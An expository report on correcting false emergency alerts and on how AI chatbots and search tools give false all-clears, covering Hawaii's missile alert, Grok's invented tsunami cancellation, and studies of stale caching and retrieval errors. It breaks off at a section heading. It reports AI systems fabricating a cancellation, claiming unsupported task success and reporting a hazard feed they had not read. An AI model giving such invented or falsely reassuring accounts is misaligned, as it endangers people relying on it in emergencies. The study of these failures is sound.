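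Sounding the sirens quickly mattered less than the state's rules assumed. A tsunami from an earthquake just off Washington could arrive within minutes, so it makes sense to sound the sirens first in that case. But a tsunami from Alaska takes hours, so the staff had time to read the bulletin twice. OPB cites a state analysis in which even a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island would give coastal towns like Westport and Neah Bay more than three hours.

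Washington also expects at least two people on duty to read a bulletin together before deciding on the sirens, a version of the safeguard that Hawaii lacked. The state is still reviewing whether they did so. A second reader would have stopped the Hawaii alert, since only one officer misunderstood the drill. But two people under the same pressure can misread the same bulletin, so an agency needs a plan for corrections even if it has good checks against errors.

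The FCC had recommended such a plan in 2018. Washington's broadcasters and emergency managers had since discussed erroneous alerts, after an accidental boil-water notice in Iowa. Minutes from the state's emergency communications committee (Washington SECC, 2023) record a rule that any erroneous activation must be reported to the FCC within 24 hours, and that local authorities must tell FEMA. These reports help regulators learn from the error, but they don't help people who are still acting on the wrong message, such as a family sitting in traffic.

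### Ontario and Los Angeles County

At 7:23 a.m. on Sunday 12 January 2020, phones, radios and televisions across Ontario carried an alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto. There was no incident. A provincial duty officer testing the system at a shift change had used the live version instead of the training one. The province's investigation found that staff were unsure how to withdraw the alert, as staff in Hawaii had been. The correction reached phones 108 minutes later, at 9:11 a.m. The delay probably did less harm than Hawaii's because the false alert had told people near the plant that they did not need to protect themselves.

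Los Angeles County retracted a mistaken alert much faster. On 9 January 2025, with several large wildfires burning, it tried to warn people near the Kenneth fire, on the county's western edge, but the warning went to phones throughout the county, which has almost 10 million residents. A report by Representative Robert Garcia later that year found that officials had selected the right area but the alerting software had failed to transmit it. The county cancelled the alert within three minutes. About 20 minutes after the alert, it sent a correction telling people to disregard the last evacuation warning, which was only for the Kenneth fire. Stray evacuation alerts continued to reach some phones over the following days, so some people who had been told to disregard one warning received others that looked much like it.

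### What a complete retraction needs

Someone who believes a wrong message has to receive the correction, connect it with that message, trust it and know what to do next. If any of these steps fails, the person goes on relying on the mistake. A complete retraction therefore meets five conditions:

1. It identifies the wrong message, so that people know what to stop believing.
2. It comes from a body with the authority to speak about that danger in that place.
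3. It uses the same channels as the wrong message, because people tend to look for news where they first heard it.
4. It reaches the same people, including those who have moved or heard the message second-hand.
5. It tells them what to do now.

| | Hawaii, 8:45 a.m. | Ontario | Los Angeles County | Clallam County, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to correction | 38 minutes | 108 minutes | About 20 minutes | At most 69 minutes |
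| Identifies the wrong message | Yes, as a "false alert" | Yes, as the previous alert | Only as the "last" evacuation warning | Called an all-clear |
| Comes from an authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses the same channels | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; sirens gave the alarm |
| Reaches the same people | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |
| Says what to do now | No | Yes; nothing to do | Partly; disregard the warning | Yes; go home |

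Ontario's correction was the most complete and by far the slowest. Speed is not among the five conditions because it is a matter of degree, and because an agency can send a quick message first and a complete one later. Hawaii's agency was right to post on social media at 8:20, 25 minutes before it could send anything better, but it should have had a full correction ready to follow.

That first post was poorly worded, however. It read "NO missile threat to Hawaii", as Honolulu Magazine's *Here's How Hawai'i Responded on Social Media* shows, and did not mention the alert. A frightened reader could have wondered whether the agency had written it before the alert or hadn't heard about the alert. Representative Tulsi Gabbard's tweet called the alert a false alarm, explained that someone had sent it inadvertently, and added that she had checked with Hawaii officials. Her message was clearer than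 the agency's, even though the agency had authority over missile warnings and she did not. Brown University's correction in December 2025 similarly reported that police had no suspect in custody without mentioning the earlier alert.

Identifying a message as the "last" one, as Los Angeles County did, is more dangerous. Other fires were burning in the county, with real evacuation orders in place. If a resident near one of them had received a genuine warning a minute before the correction, "disregard the last evacuation warning" would have seemed to refer to that warning, and the retraction of a false alarm would have been a false all-clear. The Common Alerting Protocol's `references` field prevents this confusion between machines, but a correction written for people should identify the retracted warning by its hazard, place and time.

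A smaller problem is that Clallam County's term, "all-clear", suits a danger that has passed better than one that never existed. Someone who goes home believing that a tsunami came and was harmless may underestimate the next one.

In Hawaii, the condition about authority helped the agency but also delayed people's relief. The alert's longer text said, "We will announce when the threat has ended", according to ScienceAlert, so a careful person had good reason to distrust anything less official. The Hawaii Department of Defense likewise told the public that silent sirens are a clue that an alert is false, but that people should wait for an official announcement. That clue was misleading at Pearl Harbor, where Representative Colleen Hanabusa told the Senate hearing that sirens had sounded and workers had fled the base.

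A correction can't always go out on the same channel as the original message. Washington's sirens can play recorded speech after the wail, so in principle the state could have used them to announce its mistake. But one Ocean Shores resident told KIRO 7 that he "couldn't really understand what the announcement was" when the sirens first sounded, and people who hear a second muffled announcement may run faster. For sirens that only wail, the next best choice is a phone alert to the same stretch of coast. Washington had sent no phone alert that night, so a correction by phone would also have reached people who had heard nothing, and would have needed to explain what it was correcting.

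A correction sent through the same channel as the original message may not reach everyone who heard the original, because people move and pass messages on. If a tourist in Honolulu got the Hawaii alert and phoned her parents in Ohio about it, a correction sent through Hawaiian cell towers could not reach them. An alerting authority can't find everyone who heard its message second-hand, but it can give people a correction to pass on, which is another reason to make the correction understandable without the original.

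### The continued influence effect

People can understand a correction and still reason from the false message. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had students read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned a closet containing oil paint and gas cylinders. Some students later read a correction that the closet had been empty. The students then answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions.

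Most students who read the correction could recall it, yet they still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. This happened whether the correction came soon after the false report or much later. Students relied on the closet much less when the reports also mentioned evidence of arson, which gave them another explanation. Without that evidence, learning that the closet was empty left them with no explanation except the paint and gas.

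Later work suggests that corrections remove most of the influence of false information, but not all of it. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small average effect after correction. Corrections worked less well when people attributed the false information to a credible source, when they had met it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three conditions applied to the Hawaii alert, which came from the state, appeared on phones and television, and stood for 38 minutes. Corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original error. This is evidence for having an agency retract its own message, even when another body looks more trustworthy after the mistake.

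*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and Its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews two explanations for why false information can keep influencing people after it is corrected. People may never properly connect the correction with the false information, or they may store both and later recall only the false part. On either account, a correction should name the error it replaces. The review finds little support for researchers' earlier worry that repeating a false claim in order to correct it would strengthen the claim, so an agency can safely write "our 8:07 alert about a missile was false".

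The laboratory work on fires differs from a real emergency because the students had nothing at stake and were explaining a past event, while someone in a flood is deciding whether to drive. Once people in Hawaii believed the correction, they had no reason to keep sheltering. The lingering influence of a retracted message is more worrying when the false message was reassuring and the danger is hard to see. A driver may know that the county has reinstated a flood warning and still judge the road by the earlier message that the river had fallen.

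### Why a false all-clear is harder to retract

A retraction that would be good enough for a false alarm can be a serious failure for a false all-clear. Suppose a wrong message reaches 10,000 people and the retraction reaches 9,000 of them. The other 1,000 stay in shelter longer than they need to if the message was a false alarm, but they stay in danger if it was a false all-clear. At the illustrative ratio of 50 to 1 used earlier, missing those 1,000 people does 50 times as much harm after a false all-clear as after a false alarm.

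The retraction of a false all-clear will probably reach fewer people than the retraction of a false alarm. People who have just taken shelter from a missile are holding their phones and searching for news, and many are waiting for an announcement. After an all-clear, people feel free to stop paying attention. They go to bed, or they drive back to a house where the flood has cut off the power. An ordinary all-clear gives them no reason to expect another message.

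As time passes without harm, a false alarm becomes easier to recognize, but a false all-clear seems more credible. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so by 8:45 the lack of an explosion had begun to show that the alert was false, even without an official correction. People in Talcahuano who went home between tsunami waves in 2010 could look at the sea and believe the danger was over.

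An agency that retracts a false all-clear must also ask tired people to pack the car again just after it has admitted a mistake, whereas the end of a false alarm is good news and lets people return to whatever they were doing. Some will conclude that the agency doesn't know what is happening and decide for themselves what to do. In the evacuation game described earlier, reassurance spread faster than warnings even when it was false, and an official retraction would have to overtake it.

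A false all-clear is in one way easier to retract than a false alarm, because officials have good tools for raising an alarm, and the tones of a phone alert can wake people. An agency that has wrongly lifted a warning can reissue it straight away with a template it already has, whereas Hawaii's agency had to work out how to cancel a false alarm through a system built for warnings. But the reissued warning also needs to mention the all-clear. Otherwise, people may take it for a delayed copy of the first warning, which they believe has ended. Los Angeles residents had good reason to think this when they received stray evacuation alerts after the correction.

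No experiment has compared the two kinds of retraction in a real or simulated emergency, so the size of the difference is unknown. The direction is hard to doubt, and it affects how officials should write. In the invented flood, suppose the county lifted the warning for its northern half at 16:00 because a river gauge had failed. Its message at 16:40 could read:

"County Emergency Office, 16:40: Our 16:00 message ending the flood warning in the northern half of the county was wrong. A river gauge had failed. The river is still rising. The warning is in force until 20:00 for the whole county. If you have gone home to low ground, leave now."

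This retraction fits within the 360-character limit of a phone alert. It gives the time, hazard and area of the mistaken message, and mentions the failed gauge so that people have an explanation to replace the false one. The last sentence is for the people the mistake put most at risk. The retraction still would not reach a resident who had switched off her phone and gone to bed, or an AI assistant relying on the copy of the county's web page saved at 16:05.

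## How AI systems come to tell people that a danger is over

On 29 July 2025, while the whole coast of Hawaii was under a tsunami warning, Grok told X users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves". It added that "Hawaii is safe". According to an SFGate report, republished by The Star as *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, Grok made this claim repeatedly and cited its sources incorrectly.

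Grok invented the 3:23 p.m. cancellation. The bulletins of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) include a warning at 2:43 p.m. and a notice at 3:51 that the warning "continues in effect", but nothing at 3:23. The center did not expect the first wave until 7:17 p.m., so at 3:23 no gauge in Hawaii could have shown whether the waves were significant. Maui Now reported that the warning stayed in force until 10:38 p.m. and that the advisory that replaced it ended at 8:58 the next morning, more than 17 hours after the supposed cancellation.

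Four minutes after making the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. It therefore had access to the right information, and which answer people got was partly luck. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes both this error and AI-generated videos of giant waves, many of which drew millions of views. Someone using X that evening could have ended up believing that the tsunami was enormous or that it was over.

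People also complained about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google often places above its search results. One critic, who had added "+ai" to a search to make the summary appear, called it "dangerously wrong". SFGate did not reproduce the summary, so this complaint is harder to assess than the ones about Grok. A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that Search updates quickly and automatically, and that it "now shows a dedicated alert feature" for people looking up the tsunami. He did not dispute what people had seen before the complaints. An analysis by the start-up Oumi for The New York Times later found AI Overviews accurate about 90% of the time, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). But few searches concern a warning that officials issued an hour ago, so this average is weak evidence of how accurate the summaries are in emergencies.

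Similar errors followed the shooting of Charlie Kirk six weeks later. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, an AI-written summary of news coverage, reports that Perplexity, Grok and Google's AI spread false claims, including denials that the shooting had happened. Police had not yet caught the gunman, so a denial was also a false reassurance to anyone nearby.

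X did not respond to SFGate's request for comment, and the cause of Grok's error is unknown. Research and other incidents suggest several possible causes. A system may have no access to alerts, retrieve the wrong page, confuse places or times, accept a false premise in the question, or treat a test message as real.

### No access to the alerts

In 2025 California's fire agency, Cal Fire, launched a chatbot that the governor's office promoted as a source of "near-real-time emergency information". The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) found that it drew its answers from two of the agency's websites and could not report evacuation orders. When reporters asked about job openings at the agency, the chatbot said there were none, although the state's job site listed two. A chatbot that handled evacuation orders the same way would tell people there were none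 even when some were in effect.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often a model without access to weather alerts gives false reassurance. The study grew out of an incident during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona. Fadurudeen had built a weather assistant, Stormwise, and compared it during the warning with a version that saw only the season and the current weather. The limited version said there were no active alerts, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

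Fadurudeen then recorded real alerts from 61 US cities between 19 and 23 October 2026. A script sampled these alerts across hazard types and severity levels, and stored each one as a case with the weather at the time, so that a model could answer it later as if it were live. The set has 117 cases: 69 with an active alert, 32 from US cities with none, and 16 from foreign cities that the National Weather Service does not cover. Stormwise makes the model fill in a form with a main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme", a list of steps to take and its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every case under five conditions.

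| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | "Moderate" alarm or higher on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, with Stormwise's own prompt | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, with a neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, with a neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, with a neutral prompt and an order to disclose the blind spot | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
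| Only the question "What should I do to prepare in" that city? | 0 of 69 | Not measured | Not measured |

Three calls failed, probably because complicated alerts used up almost all of the allowed answer length, so the first row has 66 answers. In the last row, the model only asked what the user was preparing for, so the zero doesn't show that it performed well.

Without access to the alerts, the model gave false reassurance in more than a third of cases. Unlike the answer in Tucson, none of these said outright that no alert existed. They described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, which leaves the user without a specific claim to check. The model also raised an alarm on almost every quiet day, so its answers were a poor guide to whether an alert was in force. One likely reason is that it had data on the current weather, while many alerts concern weather that has not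 arrived.

Alert data eliminated the false reassurance but not the false alarms. With a neutral prompt, the model still raised a concern on 87.5% of quiet days, though nearly always a "minor" one. Stormwise's prompt includes a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding only that sentence to the neutral prompt cut the false alarms from 28 to 10. Removing it from Stormwise's full prompt raised them only from none to one, so other parts of that prompt must have much the same effect.

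Fadurudeen nearly concluded, wrongly, that the instruction to disclose the blind spot reduced false reassurance. In a pilot with 16 cases, there was no false reassurance under that instruction. An automated search for certain phrases then suggested that the instruction cut the rate from 21.7% to 5.8%. When Fadurudeen read and labelled all 342 answers by hand, the benefit disappeared. The search had missed 53 of the 57 false reassurances. A developer who relied on the search would have released the instruction as a fix.

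The hand labels also have problems, because Fadurudeen assigned them alone and had built the system under test. A first pass marked six of Stormwise's 66 answers as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote a more detailed scheme, which moved answers that only played down an alert into a separate category, and the count fell to zero. Those answers may well count as false reassurance under the broader definition used here. Including them gives 3 of 66 for Stormwise and 1 of 69 for alerts with a neutral prompt, compared with 33 and 34 of 69 without alerts. The large effect of the alert data does not depend on the labelling.

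The result may not generalise, because the study tested one model, which was not Anthropic's newest, in one product during one week of October. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of that time, so short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods and tornadoes, are probably under-represented. No alert had the top severity of "extreme", and only nine were "severe", so it is unclear whether models are more careful when the danger is greater. Zero errors in 66 answers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.5%.

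### Asking a model to admit what it cannot see

When the model was instructed to say that it could not see live alerts and to point people to official sources, only 12 of its 69 answers counted as doing so, and 31 still falsely reassured the user. The rise from 26 false reassurances without the instruction could easily be chance (*p* = 0.40), so the instruction probably did no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The true figure may be above 31, because Fadurudeen counted an answer that both disclosed this limit and reassured the user only as a disclosure.

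A month earlier, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had found in *Failure-Transparent Agents* that a similar instruction did help. They gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed. For example, an attachment was missing or the data were out of date. Human annotators checked 3,600 answers for claims of success that the model had no evidence for.

| Instruction to the model | Claimed a false success | Invented details | Gave a useful answer |
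|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose limits and claim nothing unsupported | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The general instruction to be transparent worked much better on some models than others. It cut the rate of false successes from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. The four-field form cut the rate to 2% or less for every model.

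The models in *Failure-Transparent Agents* saw an error message, while the model in Fadurudeen's study received no alerts. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that models catch silent errors less often than explicit ones and tend to trust a wrong result that carries no error signal. This difference can be only part of the explanation, because the disclosure instruction told Fadurudeen's model that it could not see live alerts.

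The form may also have mattered. Stormwise asks for a severity and offers five levels, none of which is "unknown", so a model with no information still had to choose one. When Zhu and colleagues had users demand a forced choice, the first three models they tested claimed a false success 85% of the time under the basic instruction. Their four-field form instead gave the model a place to write down what was missing. Neither study isolated the form's effect, but a developer could easily test it by adding a required field for whether the assistant had checked for alerts.

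Zhu and colleagues included no tasks in which the tool worked, so they cannot say whether their form would make a model too reluctant to report a real success. A weather assistant with this problem would read the feed, find no alerts and still not say that there were none.

### The wrong page

Most commercial chatbots can search the web, so they seldom have as little information as the model in Fadurudeen's study. But they can still find the wrong page and summarise it accurately.

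Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day they took stories from six regional BBC News services, in six languages, and generated multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a date or a place, for a total of 2,100 questions. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. With web search switched off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

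Of the 1,497 classified errors, 38.8% occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant, and another 32.7% because it found a page on the same topic with different details. Retrieval failures therefore accounted for over 70% of errors. The chatbot found the right source but misread it in only 3.3% of cases. Three language models classified the errors and agreed unanimously on just 54.5% of them, so the exact shares are approximate. However, retrieval's share is too large to be explained by a few disputed labels.

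Suzgun and colleagues call the typical result a "smart wrong" answer, one that matches the page the chatbot read but doesn't correctly answer the question. In an emergency, the chatbot might summarize a notice cancelling the next county's warning. Reading the notice more carefully would not prevent the error, because the notice is genuine and the summary is accurate.

Chatbots probably handle warnings less well than BBC stories. Their retrieval failures clustered on local events and little-known names, and an evacuation order can apply to a single valley. BBC pages are also easier to find in search engines than most. Accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages, and the chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Someone who asks about a flood in a language with little news coverage may get an answer based on a less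 specific English page.

The multiple-choice format also helped the chatbots. On one day's questions, their accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when they had to answer without the five options, which a person fleeing a fire would not provide. The facts in the questions had usually stayed the same for hours, whereas officials can change a warning between a chatbot's search and its answer. Companies have released better models since February, but a better model alone does not ensure that the right county's page appears at the top of the search results.

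### The wrong place or the wrong time

Tsunami bulletins are unusually easy to mix up. For the earthquake of 29 July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center published at least three different documents headed "Tsunami Message Number 1". The one for Hawaii, issued at 1:33 p.m., announced a tsunami watch because the center was still investigating whether there was a threat. The center's *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025) for Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands announced another watch two minutes later, but it is dated 30 July because Guam lies across the date line. American Samoa got only the center's *Tsunami Information Statement Number 1* (2025), which listed the threat there as still under investigation. The third *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2025), from a separate series for other coasts, referred readers in Hawaii, Guam and American Samoa to the messages for those places, and readers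 on the US west coast to the center in Alaska.

The Alaska center issued its own numbered series of messages. Its fifth message raised the northernmost stretch of California's coast from an advisory to a warning and left the rest of the state under the advisory, according to Facebook posts archived by the National Weather Service. A summary that said "California is under an advisory" would have been falsely reassuring to people north of Cape Mendocino, even though it was correct for Los Angeles.

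Hawaii had also been through much the same thing ten days earlier. On 19 July, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Kamchatka prompted a tsunami watch for the state at 9:20 p.m., and the Pacific center cancelled it 22 minutes later, according to Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *Tsunami Watch issued for Hawai‘i; Tsunami Watch cancelled* (2025). The next day, The Week added in the headline of *Hawaii Tsunami watch cancelled* (2025) that the earthquake in Kamchatka "poses no threat". The headline was accurate on 20 July, but it also matched almost everything a worried person would have typed into a search box on 29 July. The Alaska center evidently saw the risk of confusion, because one of its posts that night stressed that the event was different from the recent alerts.

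The old cancellation is a plausible source for Grok's claim. The same center issued it for the same state after an earthquake in the same region, based on "all available data". But it ended a watch, not a warning, and came at 9:42 p.m., not 3:23. Grok could equally have relied on a mistaken post on X. Even a page about the right event can mislead if the assistant uses a stored copy from before officials updated the page.

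Suzgun and colleagues attribute 1.8% of errors purely to confusion over time, but they think this is an undercount, since many of the wrong pages were wrong because of their date. Another 1.5% came from dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as "proposed". Dropping "for the northern half" from a flood notice is the same kind of error.

A place name can also distort a model's answer when the evidence it receives is correct. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, gave 27 models satellite images from 43 disasters and asked whether the buildings were damaged. Without a place name, the models detected real damage 68.5% of the time. When the request named a place with no well-known disaster, detection of damage in the same images fell to 54.5%. Naming the place where the disaster had happened raised detection, but also raised false alarms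 on images of intact buildings from 7.4% to 12.6%. The models seem to have combined evidence from the images with associations learned about the place.

The test used images of damage, and no one has repeated it with questions about warnings. If the effect carries over, people asking about a town that has never made the news for a disaster would be the most likely to get a reassuring answer.

### A false premise in the question

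People often ask about a warning because they have heard a rumour, and their question can assume the rumour is true. Suppose someone asks, "Now that they've lifted the flood warning, which roads into town are open?" If the warning is still in force, an assistant that just lists the open roads confirms a false all-clear without mentioning the warning.

Suzgun and colleagues tested how chatbots handle such questions by changing one detail in real news stories. For instance, after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, a sheriff described the group of nine people who died. The altered question asked how she had described the six survivors, and one answer option applied her words about the dead to the survivors. A chatbot could reject the premise by choosing "Insufficient information to answer". The table compares each chatbot's results on these questions with its accuracy in the main test.

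| Chatbot | Accuracy in the main test | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | About 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did little better than guessing, which would have scored about 17% with six options. Grok 4 often reached the right answer without detecting anything wrong with the question. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected a problem far more often but then frequently failed to find the right answer.

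When a question about safety rests on an unconfirmed premise, noticing the premise is more valuable than being able to correct it. Suppose someone asks which roads are open now that the county has lifted its warning. An assistant that replies "I can't confirm that the county has lifted the warning" protects that person, even if it can't find out what the county did. Listing the open roads without questioning the premise doesn't protect them, even if the list is accurate.

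The test used only 100 altered questions for each chatbot, all in English and all designed to deceive. Real users' mistakes may be easier to spot. But a rumour that a warning is over is what a frightened person hopes to hear, and online posts may seem to confirm it. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that chatbots accept the user's version of events and then search for material that fits it.

### Test messages read as real

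The first version of Fadurudeen's dataset had ten tsunami cases, all of them tests. The National Weather Service sends test products nationwide and marks them "Test" in the `status` field, but neither the recording program nor Stormwise checked that field. Fadurudeen discovered the mistake only because one of the model's answers identified a message as a test. The final dataset excludes every message whose status is not "Actual".

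Software that does not filter out test messages can cause a false alarm by relaying a test warning as real. It could also cause a false all-clear if a drill ended with a test cancellation while a real warning was in force. Fadurudeen did not observe this, and a one-line filter would prevent it. Relying on the model to spot tests is riskier, because it might dismiss a real warning as a test.

### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

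In many of these failures, the assistant ends up treating a lack of information as good news. Fadurudeen therefore recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" and say which applies. Stormwise already does something similar for foreign cities by informing the model that the location is unsupported, instead of passing it an empty list that would look the same as a day with no alerts.

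Whether the assistant searched makes a large difference in the earlier example, where a search misses 30% of active alerts. If 30% of the people asking are in a place under an alert, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of an active alert to 11.4%, but the chance is still 30% if the assistant never searched. The sentence "I'm not aware of any alerts" fits both situations, and most people would find it mildly reassuring either way.

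| What the assistant did | What it can truthfully tell someone at 16:20 |
|---|---|
| Read the live weather feed for the user's location and found no alert | The National Weather Service feed shows no active weather alert for your location as of 16:20 |
| Searched the web and found no mention of an alert | I found no mention of an alert, but I have not checked the official feed |
| Tried to read the feed and got an error | I tried to check for alerts and could not |
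| Has no connection to the feed, or the feed does not cover the place | I cannot check alerts for your location |

Only the first answer reports a completed check, and even there the assistant needs to name what it checked. On the evening of the Brown University shooting, an assistant could have read the weather feed correctly, found nothing, and been useless to a student hiding in a classroom.

The Markup found that Cal Fire's chatbot could not report evacuation orders, which in California come from law enforcement and not from Cal Fire. Issac Sanchez, the agency's deputy chief of communications, then proposed that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer, "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident." That would be a good answer from a chatbot with access to the orders. Without that access, it would be a guess, and the people most likely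 to read it would be those near a fire.

There is good reason not to attach the same caution about unchecked alerts to every answer, because people may learn to skip it, as they skip other disclaimers. If an assistant that has read the alert feed says so and gives the time, "I could not check" will stand out in the answers where it appears.

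## How long corrections take to reach AI answers

AI search tools keep copies of the pages they read and can go on using a stale copy after the issuer has changed the page. An assistant can therefore repeat a false all-clear after the county has corrected it. For example, it can truthfully say that it checked the county's website at 16:50 and still describe the page as it stood at 16:05.

### How a search tool reads a page

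When someone asks about a flood, the tool goes through roughly five steps, and a correction can get lost at any of them.

1. The model decides whether to look at a page at all. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a guide for developers, Claude fetches a page when the request points to a particular one, and answers general questions directly.
2. The tool checks whether it already has a copy. If it does, it may never contact the county's website.
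3. If it has no copy, it requests the page. An overloaded website may return an error instead.
4. The tool converts the page to text that the model can read, and drops some of it.
5. The model answers from that text, and the tool keeps the copy for later questions, including other people's.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, handle most of these steps. They tested Google's less fully. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI services did not read text that a page adds with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser. If a county added a "warning reinstated" banner that way, human visitors would see it, but an assistant using one of these services would read only the old notice underneath. xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page, so it would miss a correction at the bottom of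 a very long one.

OpenAI's tool also rejected several file types after downloading them, including XML, the format agencies usually use to publish CAP alerts. On public websites, it rejected 98% of XML files. An ordinary page-reading tool may therefore return nothing from an official alert feed.

### What happens after a page changes

Chen and colleagues built two websites where they could change pages at any time and see every request for them. Each test page contained codes that no model could guess. The researchers gave a service the page's address and asked for one code, then changed the page, waited, and asked for another. A code from the new version showed that the service had read the update, while a code from the old version, with no new request in the website's log, showed that it had used a stored copy.

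The researchers ran the tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026, through the interfaces developers use to build their own products. The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 and two small Gemini models. Every 45 minutes for about three days, the researchers also asked each service for the current value of eight public counters, including the timestamp on the US Geological Survey's earthquake feed.

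| Service | Old answers after a test page changed | Typical lag on public counters | After the researchers fixed a page that had returned an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For about 30 minutes | About 1 hour | Made no new request for about 25 minutes |
| xAI | For a day or more | About 8 hours | Read most fixed pages promptly, but never retried a "not found" page |
| Anthropic | For a day or more | About 11 hours | Made no new request for up to 11 hours |
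| Google | Not measured; fetched the page again each time in one small test | Near zero | Not tested |

The delays after a page changed are close to a worst case, because each service had copied the page shortly before the change. But delays also occur with real pages. When Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's service about 90 popular homepages that change often, almost two-thirds of its answers relied on copies over an hour old, and 7% on copies over a week old.

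OpenAI's half-hour is also less reassuring than it seems. In about 60% of follow-up questions, its tool fetched the new version of a page but still quoted the old one. These outdated answers used about a third less input and arrived faster, as if the model had not read the new page. The researchers suspect that the tool answers from a stored copy and uses the new fetch only to update that copy. If so, the person whose question triggers the fetch still gets the old information, and the correction first reaches the next person who asks.

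In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer using a page fetched for another. They also did this across different models from the same company, so the delay in corrections reaching answers seems to come from the search tool, and a better model alone would not remove it.

Google's results are the hardest to interpret. Google's *URL context*, the guide to its tool, explains that the tool checks a stored index first and fetches a page live only if the index lacks it. The test pages were new, so they were unlikely to be in the index, but a county's emergency page might well be. Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that the index may be out of date. On the earthquake feed, Google's tool reported an error every time, yet the model still gave a timestamp, which matched the time of the question except that the year was two to four years too early. This is worse than a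 delay because the model was reporting on a hazard feed it had not read.

### Instructions, errors and age

A website can use an instruction called Cache-Control to limit how long others may reuse a copy of a page, or to forbid them to keep one. Chen and colleagues tested 19 versions of this instruction. OpenAI reused every page for about 30 minutes regardless of the instruction, and xAI reused every page throughout the 80-minute test. Anthropic also ignored the instructions until mid-October, when it began fetching a new copy of pages marked "no-store" for every question.

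A county should add "no-store" to its emergency page because doing so takes little effort, but it can't rely on that instruction to keep AI answers current. One of the public counters carries the same instruction, and Anthropic still answered most questions about it from a copy more than ten days old.

Emergency websites tend to fail when everyone visits them at once, so it matters that AI tools can keep reporting an error after a site recovers. If a county's site went down at 16:41 and came back at 16:45, Anthropic's tool might still report it as broken late that night. After OpenAI's tool resumed fetching a repaired page, 70% of its answers still quoted the original error. Telling people that the page is unavailable keeps the reinstated warning from those looking for it, although it is not a false all-clear.

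Users can't notice any of this, because none of the services showed them how old a copy was. Anthropic's interface gives developers the time of retrieval, but Chen and colleagues found no equivalent for OpenAI or xAI. A link to the source doesn't help either, since for the public homepages, xAI cited the page in nearly every answer, including the 46% in which it said it could not read the page.

These measurements cover only ordinary web pages and counters, not dedicated feeds of official warnings. The researchers gave each service an exact address, but most people just ask a question, so the answer they get also depends on what the search finds. A service's behaviour can also change within weeks, as Anthropic's did.

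The consumer apps were less consistent than the developer interfaces. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app reused a saved copy of a page for a different user in all three runs, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini reused the copy only for the same user, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time. These runs lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show how long the copies last.

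### Whether an assistant looks for changes at all

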